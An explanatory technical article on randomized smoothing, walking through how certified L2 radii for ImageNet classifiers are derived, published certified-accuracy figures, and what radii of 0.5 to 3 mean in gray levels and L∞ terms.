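# How large certified L2 radii are compared with perceptible and real-world image changes

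## What a certified L2 radius is

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that an image classifier, a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, gives the same answer when an image changes slightly. For each image, the method computes a certified radius, and no change smaller than that radius can alter the answer, whether the change comes from an attacker or a bad camera. On ImageNet, a standard test set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the radius is usually between 0.5 and 3.

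Certified L2 radii are distances between images, and such distances are hard to judge intuitively. A reader needs to know exactly what the radius measures and how the proof produces it to tell whether a radius of 1 covers a sticker on a road sign or only changes too faint to see.

### Adversarial examples and broken defenses

The wish for proofs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a wrong class of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried, and named the altered images adversarial examples. In one randomly chosen set of photographs, the altered versions look just like the originals, yet AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labels every one an ostrich.

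Random changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Randomized smoothing exploits this difference between random and worst-case changes.

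Small image changes can still fool recent models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered eight photographs of famous historical events, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range, and asked six commercial and open models whether the events were real. The share of "fake" verdicts ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. The attack used techniques about a decade old.

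Meanwhile, researchers proposed many defenses, and other researchers broke most of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the network's error fastest. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless to the attacker, so adversarial examples still existed but were harder to find. The three researchers used better search methods to defeat six of the seven completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke thirteen more defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the inventors had already tried attacks tailored to them. Some of this work no longer needs a human expert. On *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for automated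 attacks, AI agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4, since superseded, together broke 37% of the real-world defenses.

Athalye and colleagues point out the asymmetry behind this record. One successful attack refutes a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A proof can show this for a stated set of changes, but experiments can't, because they only cover the attacks somebody thought of.

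Zhang and colleagues think the set is too small to matter, writing that the radii from randomized smoothing are typically smaller than imperceptible changes. Checking that claim first requires knowing the unit in which the radii are measured.

### The L2 norm

A proof that no small change to an image alters a classifier's prediction needs a definition of "small". Randomized smoothing uses the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image. For example, if an image has only three values and they change by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, the squared changes are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. These add up to 0.09, so the L2 norm of the change is 0.3. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one, with one dimension for each value.

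Changes spread differently across an image's values can have the same norm. A change of 0.3 to one value has norm 0.3, and so does a change of about 0.17 to each of three values. The images within a given distance of the original form a ball around it, and the certified radius is the radius of such a ball. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size on ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so its ball has that many dimensions.

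### From noisy copies to a radius

Most later work builds on the version of the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same procedure, but with smaller radii.

The method begins with an ordinary network, the base classifier. Imagine adding random noise to every value of an image, drawn independently from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and doing this over and over. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class the base classifier returns most often on these noisy copies. For a neural network nobody can compute the exact probabilities, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

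1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical method for proportions, set so that it comes out too high at most once in a thousand runs.
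4. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate together with the radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. It converts the share of the curve below a point into that point's distance from the mean, in standard deviations. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 99% lies below a point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

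Suppose σ is 0.5 and the candidate comes up on about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound is p = 0.99, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Raising p to 0.999, which means a tenfold cut in the wrong answers, increases the radius only to 1.55. If all 100,000 copies agree, p is about 0.99993 and the radius stops at 1.9, or 3.8 times σ, however robust the classifier is. A much larger radius therefore takes either many more samples or more noise, and more noise obscures the content of the picture and lowers accuracy. The base classifier also needs training on noisy images, since a network that has only seen clean ones can't be expected to do well on the copies.

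Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics processor to certify one ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026), a paper on certifying with less computation, puts the time for the 50,000 images in the usual test set at more than 1,500 processor-hours.

With these settings, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier run directly on the image.

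An operator who only wants an answer can run far fewer copies (100 of them take 0.15 seconds) and have the system abstain when the two leading classes are too close to call. An attacker who stays just inside the radius cannot change the smoothed classifier's true answer, but Cohen and colleagues note that the attacker may be able to bring the classes close enough to make the system abstain. That may not matter much for a content filter, but it matters more for a vehicle that needs an answer immediately.

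### Why no smaller change can work

In the simplest case, there are two classes, A and B. Noisy copies of the original image form a round cloud of points centered on it. Suppose the base classifier returns A on at least a fraction p of this cloud. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the cloud moves by δ and keeps its shape. The smoothed classifier still returns A as long as the base classifier returns A on more than half of the moved cloud.

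The argument uses nothing else about the base classifier, so it must allow for the worst one, which returns A on a share p of the first cloud and on the smallest possible share of the second. This classifier returns A where the first cloud is densest relative to the second. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ, and it shifts steadily in favor of the second cloud in that direction. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far side. Cohen and colleagues prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing that identifies the best rule for telling two distributions apart.

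The rest is a short calculation. For the near side to hold exactly a share p of the first cloud, the boundary has to lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. A change with L2 norm ‖δ‖ carries the center of the cloud that much closer to the boundary, and the share of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A's guaranteed share of the noisy copies stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. In the worked case, the radius is 1.16. A change of norm 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the noisy copies, and a change of norm 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. At norm 1.16, the worst case is an even split.

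With more than two classes, the full formula is r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the top class and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of every other class. The sampling procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The method works with any base classifier, including networks of any size and design, which is why it could be applied to ImageNet when other kinds of certificate could not.

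The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a simple case in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although there is an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. The paper also gives a corrected procedure that runs at essentially the same speed and, on the image classifiers tested, produces certificates very similar to the usual ones. The flaw is therefore a concern mainly where someone might design a classifier to earn false certificates, and it gives little reason to distrust the published radii.

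### Why the provable set is a ball

A second theorem from Cohen and colleagues shows that the class probabilities alone cannot certify a prediction against any change with an L2 norm larger than r. For each such change, the flat-boundary classifier for that direction has the same class probabilities on noisy copies of the original image, but its smoothed version gives a different answer after the change. Someone who knows only the class probabilities cannot rule out this classifier. The set of changes that can be certified from them is therefore exactly an L2 ball, and a better analysis of the same probabilities could not add a harmless change outside it, such as a slight brightening of the whole picture.

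The certified radius reflects only what can be proved from the class probabilities, so the certificate doesn't establish whether a change outside the ball would alter the classifier's answer. The answer may hold much farther out. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed classifier never changes its answer, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. When the base classifier has a single flat boundary, however, the radius equals the true distance to that boundary. Real networks fall somewhere in between. Extra information can enlarge the provable region, and *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) obtains larger radii by also using the gradient of the smoothed class probabilities at the image.

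The certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same everywhere inside the ball, not that the answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that an image can receive a certificate even if the classifier gets it wrong or an attacker has already altered it.

### The pixel scale

A radius also depends on the scale of the pixel values, which is easy to misread in the literature. An image file usually stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values between 0 and 1, the unit pixel scale. Most networks then subtract the average of each color channel over the dataset and divide by that channel's standard deviation. Researchers use the word "normalized" for both operations. For ImageNet the three standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so the second operation multiplies every distance by about 4.4. The radius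 of 1.16 from the worked case would become about 5.1 for the same set of images.

Cohen and colleagues measure both σ and r on the unit pixel scale. They explain in their experimental appendix that they add the noise before standardizing the channels, and in their code the standardization is the first layer of the base classifier. Their abstract fits this, since it equates a norm of 0.5 with 127/255.

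The same paper uses a different scale in an experiment that compares smoothing with a rival method on small images. Cohen and colleagues followed that method's preprocessing and divided pixel values by 0.225 before adding noise. The σ of 0.6 in that experiment is therefore only 0.135 on the unit pixel scale, and the radii also need to be multiplied by 0.225 before comparison with the ImageNet figures.

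Older papers on attacks use another convention and report distortion as an average over the image. Athalye and colleagues scale their L2 distances by the number of pixels, and Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squares by the number of values before taking the root. Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.0065 for the ostrich pictures. Multiplying by the square root of the number of values, about 388 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, undoes the averaging. This gives an L2 norm of about 2.5, more than twice the radius in the worked case, even though 0.0065 looks tiny next to a certified radius of 0.5.

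## How large certified radii on ImageNet are

Certified radii vary between images, so researchers summarize a classifier by its certified accuracy at a chosen radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A misclassified image counts as a failure even if its radius is large.

### The first results and the sampling cap

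Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, a standard network of moderate size, as the base classifier. They reported a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. If wrong answers count as a radius of zero, the median photograph had a radius of just under 0.5. With a sample of 500, the standard error is about two percentage points, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

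One entry in their first table is wrong. It gives σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for radius 2.0, but with 100,000 noisy copies the radius stops at about 3.8σ, or 1.9. That cap comes from the most favorable case, in which the base classifier returns the same answer on all n copies. If its true probability of returning that answer is q, such a run has probability qⁿ. The certificate has to hold with 99.9% confidence, so the lower bound p is the value of q at which a unanimous run would still have a 0.1% chance:

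pⁿ = 0.001, and therefore p = 0.001^(1/n).

For n = 100,000, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81, so the cap is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1.0. Cohen and colleagues round the cap to 4σ in their text, which would make a radius of 2.0 just possible at σ = 0.5.

The paper's appendix has the correct figures. At radius 2.0, certified accuracy is 0% with σ = 0.5 and 19% with σ = 1.0. The classifier with σ = 1.0 gets only 44% of unaltered photographs right, not the 57% listed beside the 19% in the first table.

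Using more copies raises the cap very slowly. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 2.0 takes about 218,000 copies, all classified the same way, and a radius of 3.0 takes about seven billion. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured, processing seven billion copies of one photograph would take a graphics processor about 89 days. Many newer papers use only 10,000 copies to save time, which lowers the cap to about 3.2σ.

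### Better base classifiers

Most of the progress since 2019 has come from base classifiers that recognize noisy images more often, while the radius formula has stayed the same. A popular approach is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise. The theorem allows any base classifier, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier combined.

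At high noise levels, the denoiser sometimes produces an object of a different class. A classifier trained on these images learns to give the new object the original label. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) dropped the images in which the classifier no longer recognized the original class and trained on the rest, adjusting only about 1% of the classifier's parameters. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 reached 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for the best earlier denoising method they tested and 19% in 2019.

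Another approach is to train one network to handle both the noise and the classification, as Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) did in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They first trained the network to give nearly the same internal representation to two copies of a photograph with slightly different amounts of noise. Training this way over the whole range of noise ties the representation of a very noisy copy to that of the clean photograph. They then fine-tuned the network on labeled images, separately for each σ.

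Lei and colleagues' largest model correctly classifies 77.4% of unaltered photographs. Its certified accuracy is 64.0% at radius 0.5, 51.2% at 1.0, 40.0% at 1.5, 32.6% at 2.0 and 25.0% at 2.5. The median certified radius is therefore about 1, roughly twice the 2019 median. Lei and colleagues report no results beyond 2.5, but certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so their model's is at most 25.0% at 3.0. Among these results, only the 12% from 2019 was measured directly at 3.0.

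Comparisons across papers are rough because the result depends heavily on the size and training of the classifier behind the denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and others introduced smoothing with a diffusion model in 2022, and later papers use their method as a baseline. At radius 2.0, its certified accuracy is 21.2% in the tests of Lei and colleagues, 24.0% in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), and 29.5% in the tests of Jang and colleagues. With the large classifier that Sun and colleagues chose, the 2022 method reaches 52.4% at radius 1.0, slightly more than the newer network of Lei and colleagues.

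### The price of more noise

Certifying large radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy considerably. The smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues classify 67% of unaltered photographs correctly with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0. The added noise also reduces the share of photographs certified at small radii. At radius 0.5, for example, the classifier with σ = 1.0 certifies 38% of the photographs, compared with 49% for σ = 0.25.

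An operator has to choose σ in advance, so no single system achieves the best published figure at every radius. Cohen and colleagues certify 49% at radius 0.5 with one classifier and 12% at radius 3.0 with another. In Lei and colleagues' results, a network with σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1.0, and only σ = 1.0 can reach 2.5.

Sun and colleagues tried to make this choice less restrictive by letting a second smoothed classifier pick σ for each photograph. The original theorem assumes one σ for all images, because an attacker could otherwise change the answer by making the system switch to another σ. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. The second classifier therefore gets its own certified radius, within which its choice of σ cannot change, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. They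 allow each certificate a 0.05% chance of error, which keeps the total at 0.1%.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The column for radius 0 shows accuracy on unaltered photographs, and a dash means no result has been published for that radius.

| Smoothed classifier | σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
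| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2022 baseline | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 | – | – |
| Sun and colleagues, 2022 baseline | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | – | – |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – | – |
| Lei and colleagues | varies with radius | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | – |

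Choosing σ per image is a compromise between a small fixed σ and a large one. Even with a fine-tuned classifier, the system certifies slightly fewer photographs than a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5. But it certifies 17.0% at radius 2.0, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies none, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs is 74.0%, compared with 56.0% for a fixed σ of 1.0. In their abstract, Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative improvements over an earlier method that also varies σ, equal to between 3 and 7 percentage points. At radius 2.0 the earlier method certifies more photographs, 25.2%.

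Classifiers appear to tolerate more noise on higher-resolution images. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling the width and height of an image doubles the radius a smoothed classifier can certify. Averaging each block of two by two pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a classifier that tolerates a given σ on the small image can tolerate twice that σ on the large one. But the larger radius covers much the same visible changes, because copying a change from one pixel to the four pixels that replace it also doubles its L2 norm.

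### Certificates without sampling

Some networks can be certified without noise or voting because their designers limit the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose a network with a constant of 1 separates two classes by the sign of a score, and an image scores 0.8. A change with an L2 norm below 0.8 cannot bring the score to zero, so 0.8 is a certified radius. With more classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii found by comparing the predicted class with each other class.

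The usual way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but in most networks this bound is so loose that the certified radii become tiny. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network almost entirely from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations of the internal features and shifts between neighboring positions, and scaled it to two billion parameters. Its certificates are deterministic, without the 0.1% chance of error, and apply directly to the network that gives the answer.

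At radius 1, the largest model reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this kind. It classifies only 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. A second model, which Hu and colleagues trained for the much smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, certifies 41.2% at that radius and classifies 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. Smoothing certifies more than twice as many photographs at radius 1, so for now networks of this kind give up much accuracy for certainty and speed. Going from one to two billion parameters added only 1.3 percentage points at radius 1.

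### Radii from surrogate models

Two methods from 2026 replace the slow runs on noisy copies with a surrogate model that takes less compute, and they differ in what they prove about the original network.

The *RRISE* method trains a second network to predict, from one pass over the clean image, how the base classifier would vote on noisy copies. Before deployment, the operator compares these predictions with real votes on held-out images to get a safety margin, then subtracts that margin from every later prediction before computing a radius. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling on the benchmarks tested, so the method makes certification faster but does not enlarge the radii.

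The resulting radius applies to the real smoothed classifier, but with a weaker probabilistic guarantee. An ordinary certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of error for each image. With the surrogate, the error rate holds only on average over images from the same source as the held-out set, so the errors may fall mostly on one unusual kind of image. The proof also covers only the smoothed classifier's answer inside the ball, so it does not guarantee the surrogate's answer for an image that an attacker has already altered.

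Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report much larger radii from networks trained without noise. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, they report a certified accuracy of 75.2% at radius 1.0, compared with 39.2% for the network of Lei and colleagues. On ImageNet, they report 58.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1.0. They run the network on the clean image and use its derivatives there to estimate how noise would change the class scores, treating the internal features as linear in the noise. They then fit a simple probability distribution to the estimated scores and draw the votes from it.

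These radii are not proved for the network itself, because the radius formula requires a lower bound on the real network's votes, and Lin and colleagues compute a lower bound on the approximation's votes. They bound the error from fitting the simple distribution when the scores vary little, but not the error from treating the network as linear. That second error could be large, because the linear estimate is meant for small noise, and with σ = 0.5 the noise on a 224 by 224 pixel color photograph has an L2 norm of about 194.

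Their own benchmark gives a reason to doubt the approximation. When they applied ordinary sampling to ImageNet networks trained without noise, the smoothed classifier was certified correct on only 0.4% of photographs, even at radius 0. The approximation gives 67.0%. The two figures would be close if the approximation described the real votes well.

### Certified radii and actual attacks

A radius of 0.5 looks best when compared with what an attacker can do to an undefended network. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on clean photographs and attacked it with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. They found that smoothing substantially improved on the undefended network. The comparison favors the undefended network, because a stronger attack could only lower its accuracy, while the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy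 already assumes the worst case.

The changes in the ostrich pictures of Szegedy and colleagues have an average L2 norm of about 2.5, which gives a rough idea of how large attacks on an undefended network need to be. That figure probably overstates the size of the smallest attack, since the search targeted one particular wrong class and another may have been closer. A certified radius of 0.5 would not rule out a change of norm 2.5, but Lei and colleagues certify a quarter of their photographs at a radius of 2.5. How much of the range of smaller attacks a radius of 0.5 covers depends on the network, and a 2013 average for AlexNet is not enough to determine this for current networks.

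Cohen and colleagues also tested how far beyond the certified radius an attack on a smoothed classifier must go to succeed, using an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They took correctly classified photographs, computed the certified radius R of each, and searched for adversarial examples within 1.5R and 2R. For a radius of 0.4, the limits would be changes of norm 0.6 and 0.8. The search took 20 steps, each using a gradient averaged over 1,000 noisy copies of the photograph.

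The attack succeeded on some of the photographs. If it succeeds within 2R of a photograph, even a perfect proof could not double that photograph's certified radius, R. A better attack might still find adversarial examples for the others at the same distances. This one raised the base classifier's average error on noisy copies, which is not quite the same as giving a wrong class the most votes, and Cohen and colleagues did not set out to build the strongest attack.

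## What a radius of 0.5 to 3 means in pixels

The conversions in this section are for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, each scaled from 0 to 1. They use the square root of 150,528, which is about 388. A gray level is one step of an 8-bit value, or 1/255 on this scale.

### A change spread over the whole image

If every value changes by the same amount a, the L2 norm of the change is 388a. A uniform change of norm r therefore moves each value by r/388, or about 0.66r gray levels. That is about a third of a gray level for a norm of 0.5, two thirds for a norm of 1, and two gray levels for a norm of 3. The L2 distance between an all-black image and an all-white one is 388.

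Engineers who work on image compression usually express the size of a change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It compares the full range of a pixel value with the root-mean-square change, and a higher figure means a smaller change. On the unit pixel scale the formula is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(388/r),

which gives about 58 dB for a norm of 0.5, 52 dB for 1 and 42 dB for 3. Doubling the norm costs 6 dB.

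An 8-bit file stores only whole gray levels, so it can't record a change of a third of a level. A change of norm 0.5 can therefore move at most 11% of the values by one level each, leaving the rest unchanged. A norm of 1 can move at most 43% by one level. A norm of 3 can move 96% of the values by two levels and the rest by one.

Rounding an image to 8 bits changes it by about this much. When a program shrinks a photograph, it produces fractional values, and it rounds them when it saves the result as an ordinary image file. The rounding errors lie between minus half a level and plus half a level, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 levels. Over 150,528 values, they add up to a norm of 0.44. This figure hardly varies between photographs, because so many small errors average out. The median certified radius in the 2019 results, just under 0.5, is only slightly larger. Even if every value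 lay exactly halfway between two levels, rounding would move the image by just 0.76, so any radius above that covers all possible rounding.

This compares only the size of the changes, not how likely they are to alter a classifier's prediction. Rounding errors have an essentially random direction, and classifiers tolerate random changes far better than adversarial ones. A certificate of radius 0.5 also covers the worst change of that size.

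Changing every value by one full level gives a norm of 1.52. Brightening the whole photograph by 1% of the pixel range gives 3.9, which is outside a radius of 3.

### A change concentrated in a few pixels

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so within a given radius, an attacker who changes fewer values can change each of them more. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives a norm of √3, or about 1.73. Turning three pixels from black to white gives a norm of 3. A certified radius of 3 therefore covers this change to three of the image's 50,176 pixels, and a radius of 1 does not cover it for a single pixel.

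Cohen and colleagues write in a table caption that a perturbation with a norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8. These figures are correct only if "pixel" means a single channel value, such as the red component of one pixel. If all three channels of each pixel change equally, the same norm changes one pixel by 147 levels, ten by 47, 100 by 15, and 1,000 by about 5.

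The table shows how many gray levels each affected value can move when all three channels change equally.

| Pixels changed | Norm 0.5 | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | Norm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,176 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% (about 500) | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13 | 20 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 15 | 29 | 44 |
| 10 | 23 | 47 | 93 | 140 |
| 1 | 74 | 147 | 255 (full range) | 255 (full range) |

For a fixed L2 radius, concentrating a change on a hundredth of the pixels lets each of them change only ten times as much. This square-root relation limits how well the certificates cover object-sized changes, such as a sticker on a sign.

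### Compared with the smoothing noise

The smoothing noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a norm of about 388σ, which is 97 for σ = 0.25, 194 for σ = 0.5 and 388 for σ = 1.0. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, or about 1% of the norm of the noise. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

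A classifier can recognize a photograph under noise of norm 194 and still have a certified radius of no more than 1.9, because the noise is spread over 150,528 perpendicular directions and has a standard deviation of only σ in each. An adversarial change puts its whole length into one direction. The proof depends on how that length compares with the noise in the same direction, where a change of 1.9 is already 3.8 standard deviations. The norm of the noise a classifier tolerates therefore doesn't indicate how large an attack it can be proved to resist.

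### The same radius in the L∞ norm

Many papers on attacks limit the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. An attack "at 4/255" may move every value by up to four gray levels. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most standard threat model (the set of changes researchers assume an attacker can make). *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) calls it more realistic than the L2 setting. Blum and colleagues also use "pixel" to mean a gray level, so their "8-pixel" attack may change each value by up to eight gray levels.

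An L2 certificate covers an L∞ limit only if it covers the largest change within that limit, which moves every value by the full amount. A certified L2 radius of r therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of r/388. An L2 radius of 3 guarantees 1.97/255, slightly less than two gray levels, which would require a radius of 3.04. A 4/255 attack can reach an L2 norm of 6.1, and an 8/255 attack can reach 12.2.

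Guaranteeing a prediction against a change of one gray level in every value requires a radius of 1.52. The network of Lei and colleagues, the strongest in the earlier table at radius 1.5, certifies 40.0% of photographs at that radius, so for at least 60% its certificates do not cover every such change.

More noise cannot fix this. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 1.6 for a guarantee at 4/255 and 3.2 for one at 8/255. The latter is more than three times the whole range from black to white.

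The proof covers an attack at 4/255 only if the attack's L2 norm is within the certified radius, for example because it changes only a few values. Attacks outside the radius may still fail.

### Why CIFAR-10 conversions do not carry over

The L∞ figures quoted for smoothing often come from CIFAR-10, whose 32-by-32-pixel images have 3,072 values. Dividing an L2 radius by the square root of 3,072, which is 55.4, gives an L∞ radius seven times larger than the same L2 radius gives on ImageNet. Blum and colleagues use an L2 radius of 0.435 to certify 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which is correct for that dataset. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.435 guarantees only 0.29/255. Applying the CIFAR-10 conversion to an ImageNet radius of 3 gives nearly 14/255 instead of 2/255.

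The mistake is easy to make because papers report both datasets at the same L2 radii. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained base classifiers on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier. At radius 0.5, they certify 58% of CIFAR-10 images and 56% of ImageNet images. A norm of 0.5 is 2.3 gray levels per value on CIFAR-10 but 0.33 on ImageNet, so these similar percentages don't show equal robustness. At radius 3.5, which allows 2.3 levels on ImageNet, they certify 17% of ImageNet images. Part of the gap between 58% and 17% is due to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with ten for CIFAR-10.

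The L∞ results differ in the same way. Blum and colleagues certify 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Salman and colleagues report certified accuracies on ImageNet at nearby radii, so their accuracy at 2/255 must lie between 17% and 28%.

### Whether another kind of noise could do better

Dividing an L2 radius by 388 is a crude way to get an L∞ guarantee, but three groups have proved results that leave little hope of certifying L∞ changes to large images directly with a different noise distribution. They did so within a year of Cohen and colleagues writing in 2019 that they suspected other distributions would suit other norms.

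*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric distribution. The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d values of the noisy image and compares the total with a threshold to choose the class. The random errors partly cancel, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the same direction, the changes do not cancel and the total moves by εd. When εd is much larger than σ√d, the noise is too small to mask the change, so the certified ε can be at most a few times σ/√d. This limit applies to any certificate that relies on class probabilities alone, because such a certificate has to hold for every base classifier with those probabilities, including this one.

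With two classes, the general bound of Kumar and colleagues on the L∞ radius is

σ / √(2d(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the top class. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it comes to 2.3 gray levels on ImageNet. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76 in the same case, so no independent noise of equal strength can do more than about three times as well. This bound becomes loose as p approaches 1, but Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter one for a family that includes the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions. It stays below four times the Gaussian result for p of 0.99 or more, as long as p is not extremely close to 1. Uniform noise turns out to be far worse than Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.5 it can certify at most 0.003 gray levels, however clear the vote.

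Blum and colleagues drop the assumption that the noise is independent. A change of ±ε in every value has an L2 norm of ε√d, and at least d/2 such changes are perpendicular to one another. The noise must be wide enough to hide a change of that length in each of these directions, so its variance must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the values. Dividing the L2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best possible method for certifying a change of ±ε in every value.

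The growth rate is the important part of this theorem because its constants are loose. To guarantee a prediction at 8/255 on a 224 by 224 photograph when the top class gets 75% of the votes and the other class 25%, the theorem requires root-mean-square noise of at least 0.61, a level smoothed classifiers already use. Gaussian noise would actually need a σ of 18. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out a useful 8/255 certificate at ImageNet's usual size, though it does rule one out for large enough images.

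In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) also regard a lower bound on the noise as indirect evidence. They instead ask whether any noise distribution can keep a small change to the image from shifting the votes much, while still allowing at least some base classifier to distinguish two very different images after smoothing. They prove that when d is large and the certificate uses only the probability of the correct answer, no distribution does both well at L∞ radii on the order of 1/√d or more. Gaussian noise is optimal on this measure, up to a constant factor.

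Yang and colleagues point out two ways around their theorem. One is to collect more information about the base classifier, but an existing algorithm that does this was about 100 times slower. The other is to randomize the image in some way other than adding noise to it, such as showing the base classifier only a random subset of the pixels. That works against an attacker who changes a limited number of pixels, but in 2020 Yang and colleagues knew of no such scheme for L∞.

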